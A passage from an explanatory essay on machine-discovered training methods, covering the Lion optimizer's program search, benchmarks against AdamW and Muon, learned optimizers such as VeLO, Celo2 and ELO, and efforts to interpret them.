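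Reuse has the same problem. The simplest approach would be to train the finished network's layout, with all its code layers, from the start. doubleAI tested a version of this by comparing layers that the agent added during training with the same layers present from the beginning, and concluded that timing matters and that "evolution is mandatory". If that holds up, the design includes the order and timing of the changes as well as the final layout. Engineers could repeat every logged change at the same point in a new run. But a new run starts from different random weights and often has different data, so the weakness that a layer was meant to fix might appear later, or not at all.

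A direct test would be to replay one log on several fresh runs and compare them with runs where the agent starts over. If the replays did as well, people could study the log, remove the changes that contribute nothing and perhaps end up with a short recipe, as they did with Primer. If the replays did much worse, each new model would need its own agent working throughout training, and the agent's computation would have to be repeated for every run instead of being done once during the search.

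## Lion, an optimizer found as a short program

Lion came from an automated search, yet it takes only six lines of code. Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google found it by mutating small programs and keeping the ones that trained networks best (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). They chose programs over optimizers that are themselves neural networks partly because people can analyse programs more easily.

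### How the search worked

Each candidate was a function that an ordinary training loop called once per step. It received the weights, gradients and step size, and two arrays for storing information between steps, and it returned the change to make to the weights. AdamW also uses two such arrays, so no candidate could need more memory than AdamW. Every line of a candidate applied one of about 45 mathematical functions, such as a square root, a sine or a weighted average, to constants or earlier results. The team left out loops and if-statements because they hadn't helped in early experiments.

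Good optimizers are very rare among such programs. The best of two million random ones was still much worse than AdamW on a test that took little compute, so the evolutionary search began with a population made from AdamW. In each cycle it picked two of its 1,000 programs at random, copied the better one, mutated the copy and discarded the oldest program. A mutation inserted a random line, deleted a line, or changed one variable or constant. The search also allowed lines with no effect, since a big change might need several mutations before it did anything.

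The tests were small. For images, each program trained a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, with the pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. This took at most about 20 minutes on one TPU, Google's own AI chip. A filter rejected programs that couldn't run and detected those equivalent to an earlier program but written differently. By the end of a run, about nine in ten programs were such duplicates, so the filter cut the computing needed roughly tenfold. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. That is modest for Google, whose large models at the time trained for days on 512 newer chips, which adds up to more than 3,000 chip-days in six days.

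Chen and colleagues also ran the kind of baseline that ASI-Arch lacked. They compared the evolutionary search with a random search and with a search that could change only AdamW's constants, giving each of these two baselines four times as much computation. The evolutionary search clearly beat both.

Even so, programs often kept improving on the small tests while getting worse on larger ones, and in half of 50 runs this began early. The team therefore put programs through a funnel of increasingly large tasks. A program that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the original tests went on to one a hundred times larger, and so on, towards real tasks more than 10,000 times larger.

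The program behind Lion had 21 lines when it came out of the search. One of them subtracted a variable from itself, and nothing used the result. Automatically removing such lines left twelve, and people simplified those by hand. They saw that three lines only computed a number's sign, by squaring the number, taking the square root and dividing the original number by the result. They deleted an arcsine and a clipping operation after checking that quality didn't drop, and removed a hyperbolic cosine whose result the next step would overwrite. They also merged two averaging steps into one and slightly changed the rule. The constants in the original two steps multiply to 0.998, while the published default is 0.99, which makes old gradients fade more than five times as fast. They had picked this program over others from the search partly because it was simple.

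### One step of AdamW and Lion

In the table, *w* is a weight, *g* is its new gradient, *m* is the running average of its gradients (usually called momentum), and *v* is the running average of their squares. The step size is η, and λ sets how strongly weight decay shrinks the weight. The table omits AdamW's correction for the first few steps and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

| Operation | AdamW | Lion |
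|---|---|---|
| Combine old and new gradients | m ← 0.9m + 0.1g | c = 0.9m + 0.1g |
| Track the squares | v ← 0.999v + 0.001g² | none |
| Choose the update | u = m / √v | u = sign(c) |
| Change the weight | w ← w − η(u + λw) | w ← w − η(u + λw) |
| Store the momentum | done in the first row | m ← 0.99m + 0.01g |

Suppose w = 0.5, m = 0.1 and v = 0.04, and the new gradient is 0.3. In AdamW, m becomes 0.12 and v barely changes, so u is 0.12 / √0.04, or 0.6. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the weight falls by 0.001 × (0.6 + 0.05) = 0.00065, to 0.49935. Lion usually needs a step size three to ten times smaller and a correspondingly larger λ, so this example uses η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. Lion's combined gradient c is also 0.12, but Lion uses only its sign, so u is 1. The weight falls by 0.0001 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.00015, to 0.49985.

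If the new gradient were 30 instead of 0.3, Lion's step would be the same, while AdamW's u would be about five times larger. If the new gradient were −1, it would almost cancel the old one, leaving −0.01. AdamW's u would be −0.05, but Lion's would be −1. Taking only the sign therefore keeps one unusually large gradient from moving a weight too far, but it also moves the weight just as far on weak evidence as on strong. It also makes v unnecessary, which saves memory.

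Earlier optimizers had used the sign of the gradient, notably signSGD in 2018. Lion's newer feature is that it gives the current gradient a weight of 0.1 when choosing the update but only 0.01 when storing the momentum. When the team used a single average for both, a small vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.5 to about 78.2 per cent, below AdamW's 78.9. A separate evolutionary search, in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also produced sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's scaling and scored candidates on runs of only 500 steps.

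### What Lion gained at first

Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one mid-sized vision transformer from 75.5 to 77.4 per cent. When the team trained first on a private Google collection of 300 million pictures, Lion matched AdamW on one test with a fifth of the computation. With Lion, an image generator reached AdamW's final quality in 2.3 times fewer steps. The gains shrank when the team used strong data augmentation (random distortions of the training pictures), and the two optimizers performed almost the same on an older convolutional network.

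Results on language were weaker. On two small text collections, Lion reached the same loss up to twice as fast. But on a large, high-quality collection, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues saw no difference in perplexity at any point in training between Lion and Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. Models trained with Lion scored slightly higher on benchmarks, averaging 61.7 against 61.3 over 21 language-understanding tasks at the largest size, but the team calls perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They also observed that the gap between optimizers tends to close when the data are plentiful and good, as they generally are in commercial pretraining.

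Lion has practical advantages even where it learns no faster. It stores one array where AdamW stores two, and its steps ran 2 to 15 per cent faster in Google's tests. According to the preprint of February 2023, Google also used Lion at a large scale on a different kind of model, in the system that predicts clicks on search advertisements.

### An explanation eight months later

Nobody had derived Lion from a principle, so at first people could read it but didn't understand why it worked. In October 2023, *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, as Lyapunov Predicts*, by Lizhang Chen, Bo Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, supplied part of the missing theory. It proved that Lion minimizes the loss under the constraint that every weight stays between −1/λ and 1/λ.

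Half of this follows from the update rule. With λ = 1, a weight of 1.2 has a decay term of 1.2. The sign term is never larger than 1, so the weight shrinks whatever the gradient is. Weights outside the limits therefore move back inside. In the group's test on a small image network with λ = 10, all the weights lay between −0.1 and 0.1 after about 200 steps.

Proving that Lion then lowers the loss within those limits is harder, because momentum can temporarily move a weight in a direction that raises the loss. The standard approach is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises as the process runs. The Texas group worked backwards from the inequalities such a function had to satisfy and, with what they call "some guesswork", found one that combines the loss with the momentum. The cleanest version of the proof treats the steps as infinitely small.

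The theory gives useful predictions. For example, the function (x − 1.5)² has its minimum at 1.5. With weight decay λ = 0.5, the limit on x is 2, so Lion can reach the minimum. With λ = 1.5, the limit is 0.67, and Lion gets stuck there. An engineer can now see why too much weight decay is harmful and roughly how much is too much. *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025) summarizes later work that added rates at which Lion approaches a solution. But none of this explains why Lion beat AdamW on images and only tied with its rival on large language models, so Lion is still only partly understood.

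### Badly tuned baselines

Many papers introducing new optimizers have claimed that they are 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) suspected that much of the claimed speedup came from careless use of AdamW. Their Stanford benchmark, which appeared at ICLR 2026, compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, including Lion, on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

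The suspicion was right. Several earlier papers had borrowed their AdamW settings from GPT-3, and for a model of 100 million parameters, changing only the step size made AdamW twice as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't solve the problem, because Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. So for each optimizer, Wen and colleagues varied one setting at a time and kept each improvement until no further change helped. For the largest models, where this would have taken too much compute, they extrapolated the best settings from smaller ones.

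They also compared models only at the end of training. Step sizes normally shrink towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while that happens, so an early lead may not predict which optimizer finishes ahead.

The benchmark measures an optimizer's speed by how much data it needs to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the other one is 1.4 times as fast. After equal tuning, no rival was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and that was on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best was only 1.1 times as fast. Even this small advantage didn't lead to higher scores on benchmark tasks, where AdamW averaged 67.2 per cent and Muon, one of the fastest optimizers, averaged 67.0.

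Lion was at most 5 per cent slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but its disadvantage grew with model size up to 520 million parameters, the largest size the team tested it on. The benchmark counts tokens, so it leaves out Lion's lower memory use and quicker steps, which could make up for a 5 per cent loss. Lion seems about as good as AdamW at this scale and cheaper to run. That is a respectable result for a search, but far from the twofold speedup in the original paper's best language experiment.

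### Muon

People designed the optimizers at the top of the benchmark, all of which treat a layer's weights as a matrix. The most successful so far is Muon, by Keller Jordan and colleagues.

Unlike AdamW and Lion, Muon takes into account how the weights in a layer change together. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its averaged gradient is a matrix with rows (2.0, 1.9) and (1.9, 2.0). This matrix is the sum of a pattern in which both inputs act in the same way, with a strength (or singular value) of 3.9, and one in which they act in opposite ways, with a strength of 0.1. Lion would turn all four entries into 1, which keeps the strong pattern and erases the weak one. Muon sets both strengths to 1, giving the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the network also learns from the weak pattern.

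Finding the strengths exactly would be slow, so Muon instead repeats a few matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very fast. Each round pushes all the strengths closer to 1. In the simplest version, a strength s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 turns into 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. In practice, Muon uses a faster formula of the same kind. Like Lion, it stores only one array, the momentum. AdamW usually still handles the parts of a model that Muon suits poorly, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

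The theory that people developed to explain Lion, a machine's discovery, also explains Muon, which people designed. The Texas group had proved that the method still works when other functions replace Lion's sign, with each function imposing a different constraint. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen et al., 2026) shows that Muon, when used with weight decay, belongs to this family. Lion limits the size of every weight, while Muon limits the largest singular value of every weight matrix.

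Several makers of large models have switched to Muon. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens with a variant of it, and the loss never spiked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as models trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Muon for most of the model because the model learned faster and more stably with it, and keeps AdamW for the token table, the output layer and a few small components.

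Moonshot was partly lucky, according to *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a variant of Muon with less overhead. Muon needs whole matrices, but large training runs split each matrix across many chips. Moonshot's software happened to store the data in a layout that suited Muon, and newer releases have dropped that layout. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small matrices, which keeps the extra work manageable. Other companies may incur more overhead for the same benefit.

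### The comparisons of 2026

Wen and colleagues fitted curves to their results and predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters, at least with 20 training tokens per parameter. Larger experiments suggest that this prediction was too pessimistic. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA on a trillion tokens. It was a mixture-of-experts model that used only 8 billion of its weights for each token. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, even though it processed twice as many tokens per step. Larger steps are commercially useful because they let a company spread the work over more chips. At very large sizes AdamW became unstable, while Muon still trained well.

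On benchmarks, the model trained with Muon averaged 63.5 per cent on coding against 59.0 for the one trained with AdamW, but 80.8 against 84.0 on mathematics. Khona and colleagues set the step sizes by a rule that makes every optimizer's updates equally large, rather than tuning each optimizer separately. This is a sensible way to save money on models of this size, but it is close to the shortcut Wen and colleagues warned about. SOAP, another human-designed matrix method, did slightly better than Muon in the same study after the team fixed its instabilities, though it needs much more memory.

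Studies also disagree about whether the advantage fades with size. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), AdamW needed 1.55 times as much computation as Muon to reach the same loss. The two fitted curves were almost parallel, so the advantage didn't fade over the sizes tested. The curves also show why baselines need so much care. Loss falls so slowly with computation that using 1.55 times as much lowers it by only about 2 per cent. If poor tuning leaves AdamW's loss just 1 per cent too high, an optimizer that is no better than well-tuned AdamW will look about 1.2 times as fast.

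Muon has drawbacks that a comparison by tokens leaves out. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) reports tests on small models with a single chip, in which Muon had lower loss than AdamW in all 20 comparisons at equal data. But the standard implementation of Muon spent more than half of the training time on the optimizer, and at equal training time AdamW was ahead on language. The optimizer's share of training time is much smaller in large, well-engineered runs; Wen and colleagues cite figures below 10 per cent. In the small-model tests, Muon was also more sensitive to its settings. When these were drawn at random from a fixed list, its results were on average 13.7 per cent worse than the best available, against 7.5 per cent for AdamW.

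Pretraining loss is also not the final goal, because companies then fine-tune a model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that with enough pretraining data, models pretrained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon, and that larger models reached this point with fewer tokens per parameter. If that holds at commercial scale, it is a serious problem for Muon, since companies often train on far more data per parameter than researchers do. Muon did better in the tests in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026). A model of 1.2 billion parameters, trained on eight times the usual research amount of data, solved 33.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems with Muon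 for both pretraining and fine-tuning, and 27.8 per cent with AdamW for both. Both results could be right if the reversal needs still more data, but nobody has settled this.

### Lion's place

Lion has not outcompeted the best human designs for training language models. It performs about as well as a well-tuned AdamW on small models. Its main attraction was that it needs less memory than AdamW, but Muon also needs less, and the large developers that have moved away from AdamW have mostly gone to Muon. The 2026 comparisons between Muon and AdamW don't include Lion.

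The search that found Lion could not have found Muon, because its functions included square roots, hyperbolic sines and the constant π, but no matrix multiplication. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the search space favours familiar optimizers and lacks what more advanced ones need. Adding matrix multiplication would have been easy, but someone had to know it was worth adding. Even then, a program without loops would have needed a dozen or more extra lines to even out the strengths, and evolution would have had to assemble them one mutation at a time.

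## Optimizers that are themselves neural networks

The search that found Lion changed a program one line at a time and could use only the functions that people had listed. Another approach is to make the update rule a small neural network, called a learned optimizer. The network's behaviour changes gradually as its weights change, so a search can adjust all the weights at once. The learned optimizer trains the much larger model that people want to use.

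### From gradient to update

At every training step, the optimizer network runs once for each weight in the model. In a common design, its input is a list of numbers about that weight. *Celo* (2025) describes this design as a drop-in replacement for rules such as Adam. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 39 numbers.

The list includes the weight's current value, its gradient, and three running averages of its past gradients, which cover roughly the last 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. It also includes a running average of the squared gradients, and averages for the weight's whole row and column in its layer. The row and column averages take little memory, because a layer with a million weights may have only a thousand rows and a thousand columns. Eleven more numbers encode how many steps the training has taken.

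From this list the optimizer network computes a direction *d* and a magnitude *m*. The original version has two hidden layers of four units each and 197 weights in total, and later versions have a few hundred or a few thousand. The model's weight then changes by a fixed formula:

new weight = old weight − 0.001 × d × e^(0.001 × m)

If d is 2 and m is 100, the weight falls by about 0.0022. The two small constants keep the updates small at the start, when the optimizer network is still random. The optimizer network handles each weight separately, so the same network can train a model of any size.

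People still use a lot of their knowledge to choose the inputs. One of the 39 numbers is Adam's update, so an optimizer network that copied this number to its output would behave almost exactly like Adam. The search is therefore for a better way to use the same inputs, with Adam available from the start.

### Setting the optimizer's own weights

Meta-training uses two loops. The inner loop trains a practice model with the current optimizer network. The outer loop measures the result, usually by the average loss over the run or the final loss, and adjusts the optimizer network to improve the next run.

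The obvious way to adjust the optimizer network is again gradient descent, working backwards through the whole training run it controls. Finding how a small change in the network affects the loss 1,000 steps later means multiplying together the effect of each step on the next. A small difference that grows by 5 per cent at each step is more than 10²¹ times larger after 1,000 steps, and one that shrinks by 5 per cent at each step almost disappears.

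Even an exact gradient can be useless for meta-training, because a slightly larger step early in a run may change the rest of the run. A graph of the final loss against one of the optimizer network's weights can therefore look like a hillside covered in tiny spikes. The gradient gives the slope of a single spike instead of the overall slope of the hillside, which is what meta-training needs.

Evolution strategies estimate the slope of the hill by trying settings on either side. They add small random changes ε to the optimizer network's weights φ and run the training, then subtract the same changes and run it again:

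slope ≈ average of ε × [L(φ + ε) − L(φ − ε)] / (2σ²)

Here L is the loss from the inner run and σ is the typical size of the random changes. Suppose there is one weight, φ = 1, and both ε and σ are 0.1. If the run with φ = 1.1 gives a loss of 2.9 and the run with φ = 0.9 gives 3.1, the estimated slope is −1, so the weight should go up. Averaging over many random changes smooths out the spikes.

The drawback is that every comparison takes two complete training runs. A 2021 refinement, persistent evolution strategies, cuts the runs into short segments and updates the optimizer network after each one, while the practice model continues from where it left off. It also keeps a running total of the random changes made so far. Without that total, it would favour changes that help for the next 50 steps but do harm later.

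### VeLO

In 2022 a team at Google tried to improve learned optimizers by scaling up their training, as had worked for language models. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes meta-training on between 1,000 and 4,000 TPUs for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts that at about ten times the computation used to train GPT-3.

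VeLO has two levels of networks. For each weight matrix in the model, an LSTM (a type of network that keeps a memory from one step to the next) receives summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed, and generates the weights of a tiny network that updates the matrix's individual entries. Because the LSTM runs once per matrix rather than once per weight, it can be fairly large without slowing training much. The team trained VeLO on practice tasks that included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. They ran each practice task to the end and scored only the final loss.

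VeLO was designed to need no tuning. On 83 small test tasks, each taking under an hour on a single chip, it beat each of 15 hand-designed optimizers with tuned step sizes. It was more than four times as fast as tuned Adam on about half of the tasks. It also beat NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, on more than 85 per cent of the tasks, although the team had tried 1,000 settings of NAdamW on each. These are very good results, but the test tasks were similar to the tasks VeLO was trained on.

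VeLO performed worse on larger models. It matched a heavily tuned Adam on mid-sized vision transformers but fell behind on the largest, at about 650 million parameters. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned Adafactor, even though VeLO processed four times as much data per step. Metz and colleagues put VeLO's limit at about 500 million parameters. Few of the models it was trained on were even a twentieth of that size.

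VeLO also had trouble with long runs. Its meta-training had covered runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a chemistry task, it did better in 46,000 steps than the usual optimizer did in 184,000, but its results with 200,000 steps or more were worse than in its shorter runs. It also did badly when people extended a finished run or continued from a model that another optimizer had trained, both of which companies do routinely.

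A year later Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO on four larger workloads from a public benchmark, which sets a target for each workload and a time limit for reaching it. Adam with default settings reached all four training targets in time, and VeLO reached one. VeLO also has something to tune after all, because it must be given the length of the run in advance. When Rezk and colleagues gave it 75 per cent of the true length, it reached a different target and missed the one it had reached before.

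VeLO did much better on data held back from training, where it reached three of the four targets and had the best overall score for time. Rezk and colleagues think this is partly an accident. Some of the models were overfitting (learning their training examples too closely), so an optimizer that fits the training data less well can do better on the held-back data. They may be right, but their verdict on VeLO is a little harsh, because people who train models generally care more about new data than about the training set. Their main point is still fair, since VeLO could justify the huge amount of compute used to train it only by saving time on many new tasks, and it didn't do so reliably.

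### Rescaling for wider networks

One cause of VeLO's failures is that an update small enough for a narrow layer can be too large for a wide one. If a unit adds up 100 inputs, each of size 1, and an optimizer raises every weight by 0.01, the sum rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs and the same change to each weight, the sum rises by 100, which could wreck the network. If an optimizer network has only trained narrow layers, its own training hasn't rewarded making smaller updates for wide ones.

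People had already solved this for hand-designed optimizers with the maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of scaling rules from 2021. In *µLO*, Thérien, Joseph and colleagues (2026) derived the corresponding rules for learned optimizers, including VeLO's design. The main rule divides the update to each hidden layer by the number of inputs to that layer. They then meta-trained optimizers on simple image classifiers at most 1,024 units wide, for 1,000 steps at a time.

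Thérien and colleagues tested the rescaled optimizers on 35 tasks, which included training vision transformers and language models. On networks wider than those in meta-training, the rescaled optimizers did substantially better than learned optimizers of the same design with the same meta-training compute. They also did better on networks five times deeper and on runs 25 times longer, which the theory doesn't explain. Thérien and colleagues report that the rescaled optimizers also beat hand-designed ones, including AdamW, for which they tried more than 500 settings on each task. But they chose those settings at a width of 1,024 and kept them for wider networks, where AdamW usually needs a smaller step size. They also tested a version of Adam with the μP rules, which is a fairer comparison.

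The gain had limits on long runs. μLO became unstable early in 150,000-step training runs on vision transformers, and one of those runs finished only with a hand-written step-size schedule.

### Celo2: 4.5 GPU-hours

*Celo*, an earlier optimizer from the group that made Celo2, cut meta-training to 24 GPU-hours, but it learned its own step-size schedule and did not generalize to large models. In Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues let the user choose the step size and schedule, as with AdamW, and the optimizer network decides only the pattern of the update.

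Celo2 also normalizes the optimizer network's output. After the network has computed the changes for a whole weight matrix, Celo2 divides them by their root-mean-square size (roughly, their typical size). If the raw changes are 3 and 4, the root mean square is about 3.54, and the normalized changes are 0.85 and 1.13. Raw changes of 300 and 400 give the same result. The network therefore can't make the update as a whole too large or too small, even in strange situations.

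The full version of Celo2 also uses Muon's main step, which evens out the strengths of the patterns in the update, and then normalizes the result. In the language-model tests, Adam, rather than Celo2, updates some parts of the model, such as the token table.

Meta-training took 4.5 hours on one GPU. The practice models were tiny classifiers for four image datasets, including handwritten digits and house numbers, with all images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Each practice run lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps. The resulting optimizer trained a language model of 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the practice models, on 10 billion tokens. Training remained stable and reached a lower loss than with AdamW or VeLO. On a vision transformer, the optimizer needed about half as many steps as VeLO to reach VeLO's final loss. On three Atari games, it did about as well as AdamW, while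 VeLO stalled at much lower scores.

AdamW may have performed below its best in the largest run. Its step size was 0.0002, the published setting for the GPT-3 model of that size, and Wen and colleagues had found that borrowing settings from GPT-3 handicaps AdamW. AdamW also used a decay of 0.999 for its average of squared gradients, whereas Moudgil and colleagues had found, by testing on a language model, that Celo2 worked better with 0.95 for the same quantity. So they used language-modelling results to choose Celo2's constants, although its weights were never trained on language.

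A comparison with Muon on a model of 124 million parameters is more revealing, because one version of Celo2 differed from Muon only in evening out the optimizer network's output instead of the average gradient. That version finished with a loss of 3.35588 and Muon with 3.35636, a difference too small to matter. The standard version of Celo2 was slightly worse than Muon, at 3.36785. At that model size, the learned part was about as good as the simple running average it replaced.

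Running a neural network for every weight slows training less than one might expect. A version of Celo2 without the step taken from Muon took the same time as Adam, and the full version took about 1.3 times as long. In three of Rezk and colleagues' workloads, VeLO was 1 to 39 per cent slower per step than hand-designed optimizers. Byrnes's prediction that opaque learning algorithms would run many orders of magnitude slower does not hold for optimizers, probably because the opaque part is small and people wrote the code around it. Memory is a bigger problem. Adam stores three numbers per weight, including the weight itself, and Celo2 stores about five.

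### ELO: longer runs and a human teacher

Meta-training normally starts every practice run from a random model. Huang and colleagues argue that this wastes computation, because the optimizer network soon learns to handle the early steps but keeps repeating them, while its failures come later in the run. Their method, ELO, which appeared in July 2026, saves the practice model when its loss was lowest in a run, just before progress stopped or the run went wrong. The next run starts from a saved model four times out of five.

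On its own, this made meta-training unstable, because a barely trained optimizer's mistakes accumulate over a long run. ELO therefore adds a hand-designed optimizer as a teacher. At first the teacher makes all the updates, and the optimizer network learns to match their direction and size, with more weight on direction. Control then shifts gradually to the optimizer network, and the goal shifts from imitation to lowering the loss. Adam was the best teacher for the plain design with 39 inputs, and Muon was the best for Celo2.

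The table gives ImageNet accuracy after 50,000 steps, averaged over three runs. Huang and colleagues tuned the step size, weight decay and data augmentation for each optimizer.

| Optimizer | ResNet-50, % | Vision transformer, % |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81 | 74.03 |
| Plain learned optimizer | 65.31 | 32.10 |
| Plain learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08 | 75.15 |
| Celo2 | 75.76 | 75.86 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11 | 76.42 |

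The best learned optimizer beats AdamW by 0.3 points on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and by 2.4 on the vision transformer, in a comparison that doesn't include Muon. On language models, Celo2 with ELO beat AdamW at all three sizes tested. It also beat Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than strong hand-designed ones do, which counts against using them in commercial training, where models are far larger.

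These results are stronger evidence against AdamW than Celo2's own, because Huang and colleagues tried AdamW step sizes up to 0.01 for language models. The values they tried were about a factor of three apart, so some of AdamW's deficit could still come from coarse tuning.

### Hand-written rules against compute

Metz and colleagues presented VeLO as a case of the bitter lesson. They expected learned algorithms to replace hand-designed parts throughout machine learning as compute and data grew. Training VeLO took four thousand TPU-months, or about 2.9 million chip-hours, which is some 650,000 times the 4.5 chip-hours used for Celo2. The chips differ, but that difference can't plausibly account for the gap. Celo2 was much better on large models, and its main changes were rules that people wrote.

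Moudgil and colleagues measured the effect of some of these rules on a 30-million-parameter language model, using the version without Muon's step. The loss was 3.81 with normalized output and 3.96 with raw output. Adding the normalization only after meta-training didn't help, so the optimizer network has to learn with it in place. Leaving out random rescaling of the practice models, another human idea, raised the loss to 4.42. VeLO's meta-training also included distortions of this kind, so they don't explain why Celo2 did better.

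The comparison isn't entirely fair. VeLO had the harder task of removing tuning altogether, and its makers spent compute on learning the schedules that Celo2's users have to supply. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven step sizes for Celo2, and trying several of them on a frontier model would be very expensive. ELO also shows that normalization isn't the only way to get a learned optimizer to work on larger models. The plain design has no normalized output, yet better meta-training raised its accuracy on the vision transformer from 32 to 75 per cent. But it first learned to imitate Adam, so the human knowledge came from Adam rather than from normalization.

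A defender of the bitter lesson can reply that none of this tests it properly, since Sutton expects human knowledge to help at first. They can add that dividing an update by its own size is a general constraint, more like convolution than knowledge about a particular task. On this view, VeLO used a lot of compute on a poor design, and the right test is to give the new recipe as much compute as VeLO had. Huang and colleagues believe large-scale meta-training is crucial for learned optimizers to work more broadly, but they didn't have the computing power to try it.

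That reply is reasonable, and a first experiment would take relatively little compute. A thousand times Celo2's meta-training is 4,500 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what ASI-Arch used to search for architectures. Someone could meta-train the same design with 5, 500 and 5,000 GPU-hours, include small language models in the practice tasks, and compare each result with a well-tuned Muon at several model sizes. If the learned optimizer's advantage grew with each increase in meta-training and did not shrink on larger models, that would be the first good evidence from optimizers for the wide reading of the lesson.

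There is some reason to expect only small further gains from optimizer networks. When Moudgil and colleagues enlarged the network's hidden layers from 8 units to 16 or 32, the loss got slightly worse. They didn't increase the meta-training to match, so a larger network might still do better with more of it. But the optimizer network nearly tied with Muon, so there may not be much left for it to improve once people have fixed the size of the update and evened out its strength across directions. The network works on one weight at a time and, apart from a few row and column averages, has no information about the other weights. A big gain may need a richer design, which people would probably have to invent too.

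### Looking inside

Learned optimizers are opaque, but a group at Google found out a good deal about some small ones in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* (Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues, 2020). The group trained a separate optimizer for each of four simple problems, the largest a digit classifier with 82,250 weights. Each optimizer was a recurrent network whose only input was the gradient, so unlike the later designs, it did not start with ready-made averages. All four beat momentum, RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam) and Adam, even though the group had tried 2,500 settings of these for each problem.

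The researchers' main tool was a graph. They froze the optimizer's memory at one moment, fed in different gradients and plotted the resulting change to the weight. For plain gradient descent, the graph is a straight line whose slope is the step size. The learned optimizers' graphs were straight in the middle but flattened out at both ends, which limited the effect of very large gradients. Engineers add the same kind of limit by hand, a technique called gradient clipping.

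During training, the whole graph shifted up or down depending on recent gradients, as it does with momentum. To check this, the group approximated the optimizer's memory with linear equations near the point where it settled. The equations had the same form as momentum and gave the rate at which old gradients fade. In some cases this rate exactly matched the best value people had found by tuning.

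Two of the optimizers also kept a step-size schedule in memory, though nobody had programmed one. When the gradient was held at zero, their memory still drifted along a fixed path, and the slope of the graph changed as it did. All four optimizers reduced the slope after large gradients, much as RMSProp does but through a different mechanism. The optimizer for the digit classifier used different step sizes for different layers, though the group warns that this finding is only a correlation.

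Training had reproduced several standard techniques in the learned optimizers, with at least one new way of carrying them out. That makes the optimizers less mysterious, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues say they "still lack a holistic picture" of how the parts work together. Finding a technique such as momentum inside an optimizer also doesn't show when it will fail. People learned by running VeLO, not by studying its weights, that it breaks down above 500 million parameters or after 200,000 steps.

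VeLO is also much harder to analyse than the optimizers of 2020. Metz and colleagues call learned optimizers "even more inscrutable than hand-designed optimizers". They studied VeLO mostly by observing its behaviour, and their observations don't explain why it behaves as it does. VeLO raised its step sizes at the start of a run and lowered them later, as people do. But within a single model, the step sizes for different layers could differ by a factor of a million. None of the hand-designed optimizers they examined did this. The loss often stayed high for much of the run and then dropped steeply just before the end.

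Celo2 should be easier to understand. Its optimizer network has a few hundred weights and no memory of its own, and everything it retains is in running averages that people defined. One could plot its output against each input, or look for a short formula that gives nearly the same updates, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested for their own optimizers. If such a formula worked as well as the network, people could use and study it instead, and Celo2 would have become a way to find readable optimizers like Lion. Because of its output rule, anyone can already calculate the overall size of Celo2's next update to a matrix without knowing the optimizer network's weights, which was not possible with VeLO.

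## DiscoRL, a learned rule for reinforcement learning

DiscoRL, a learned rule for reinforcement learning from Google DeepMind, has a better record than VeLO. Agents trained with it outscored agents trained with the best hand-designed rules on Atari games, and it also worked well in games that weren't used to develop it. The rule is a neural network, so it is as opaque as VeLO. The network has 754,778 weights, according to Asystemoffields in *disco-103*, a conversion of the released version to another programming framework.

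### What the rule replaces

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, picks an action, receives a reward (often zero) and repeats. Its policy gives the probability of each action. Training is meant to raise the total reward, but a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. Most hand-designed algorithms handle this by also training a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come.

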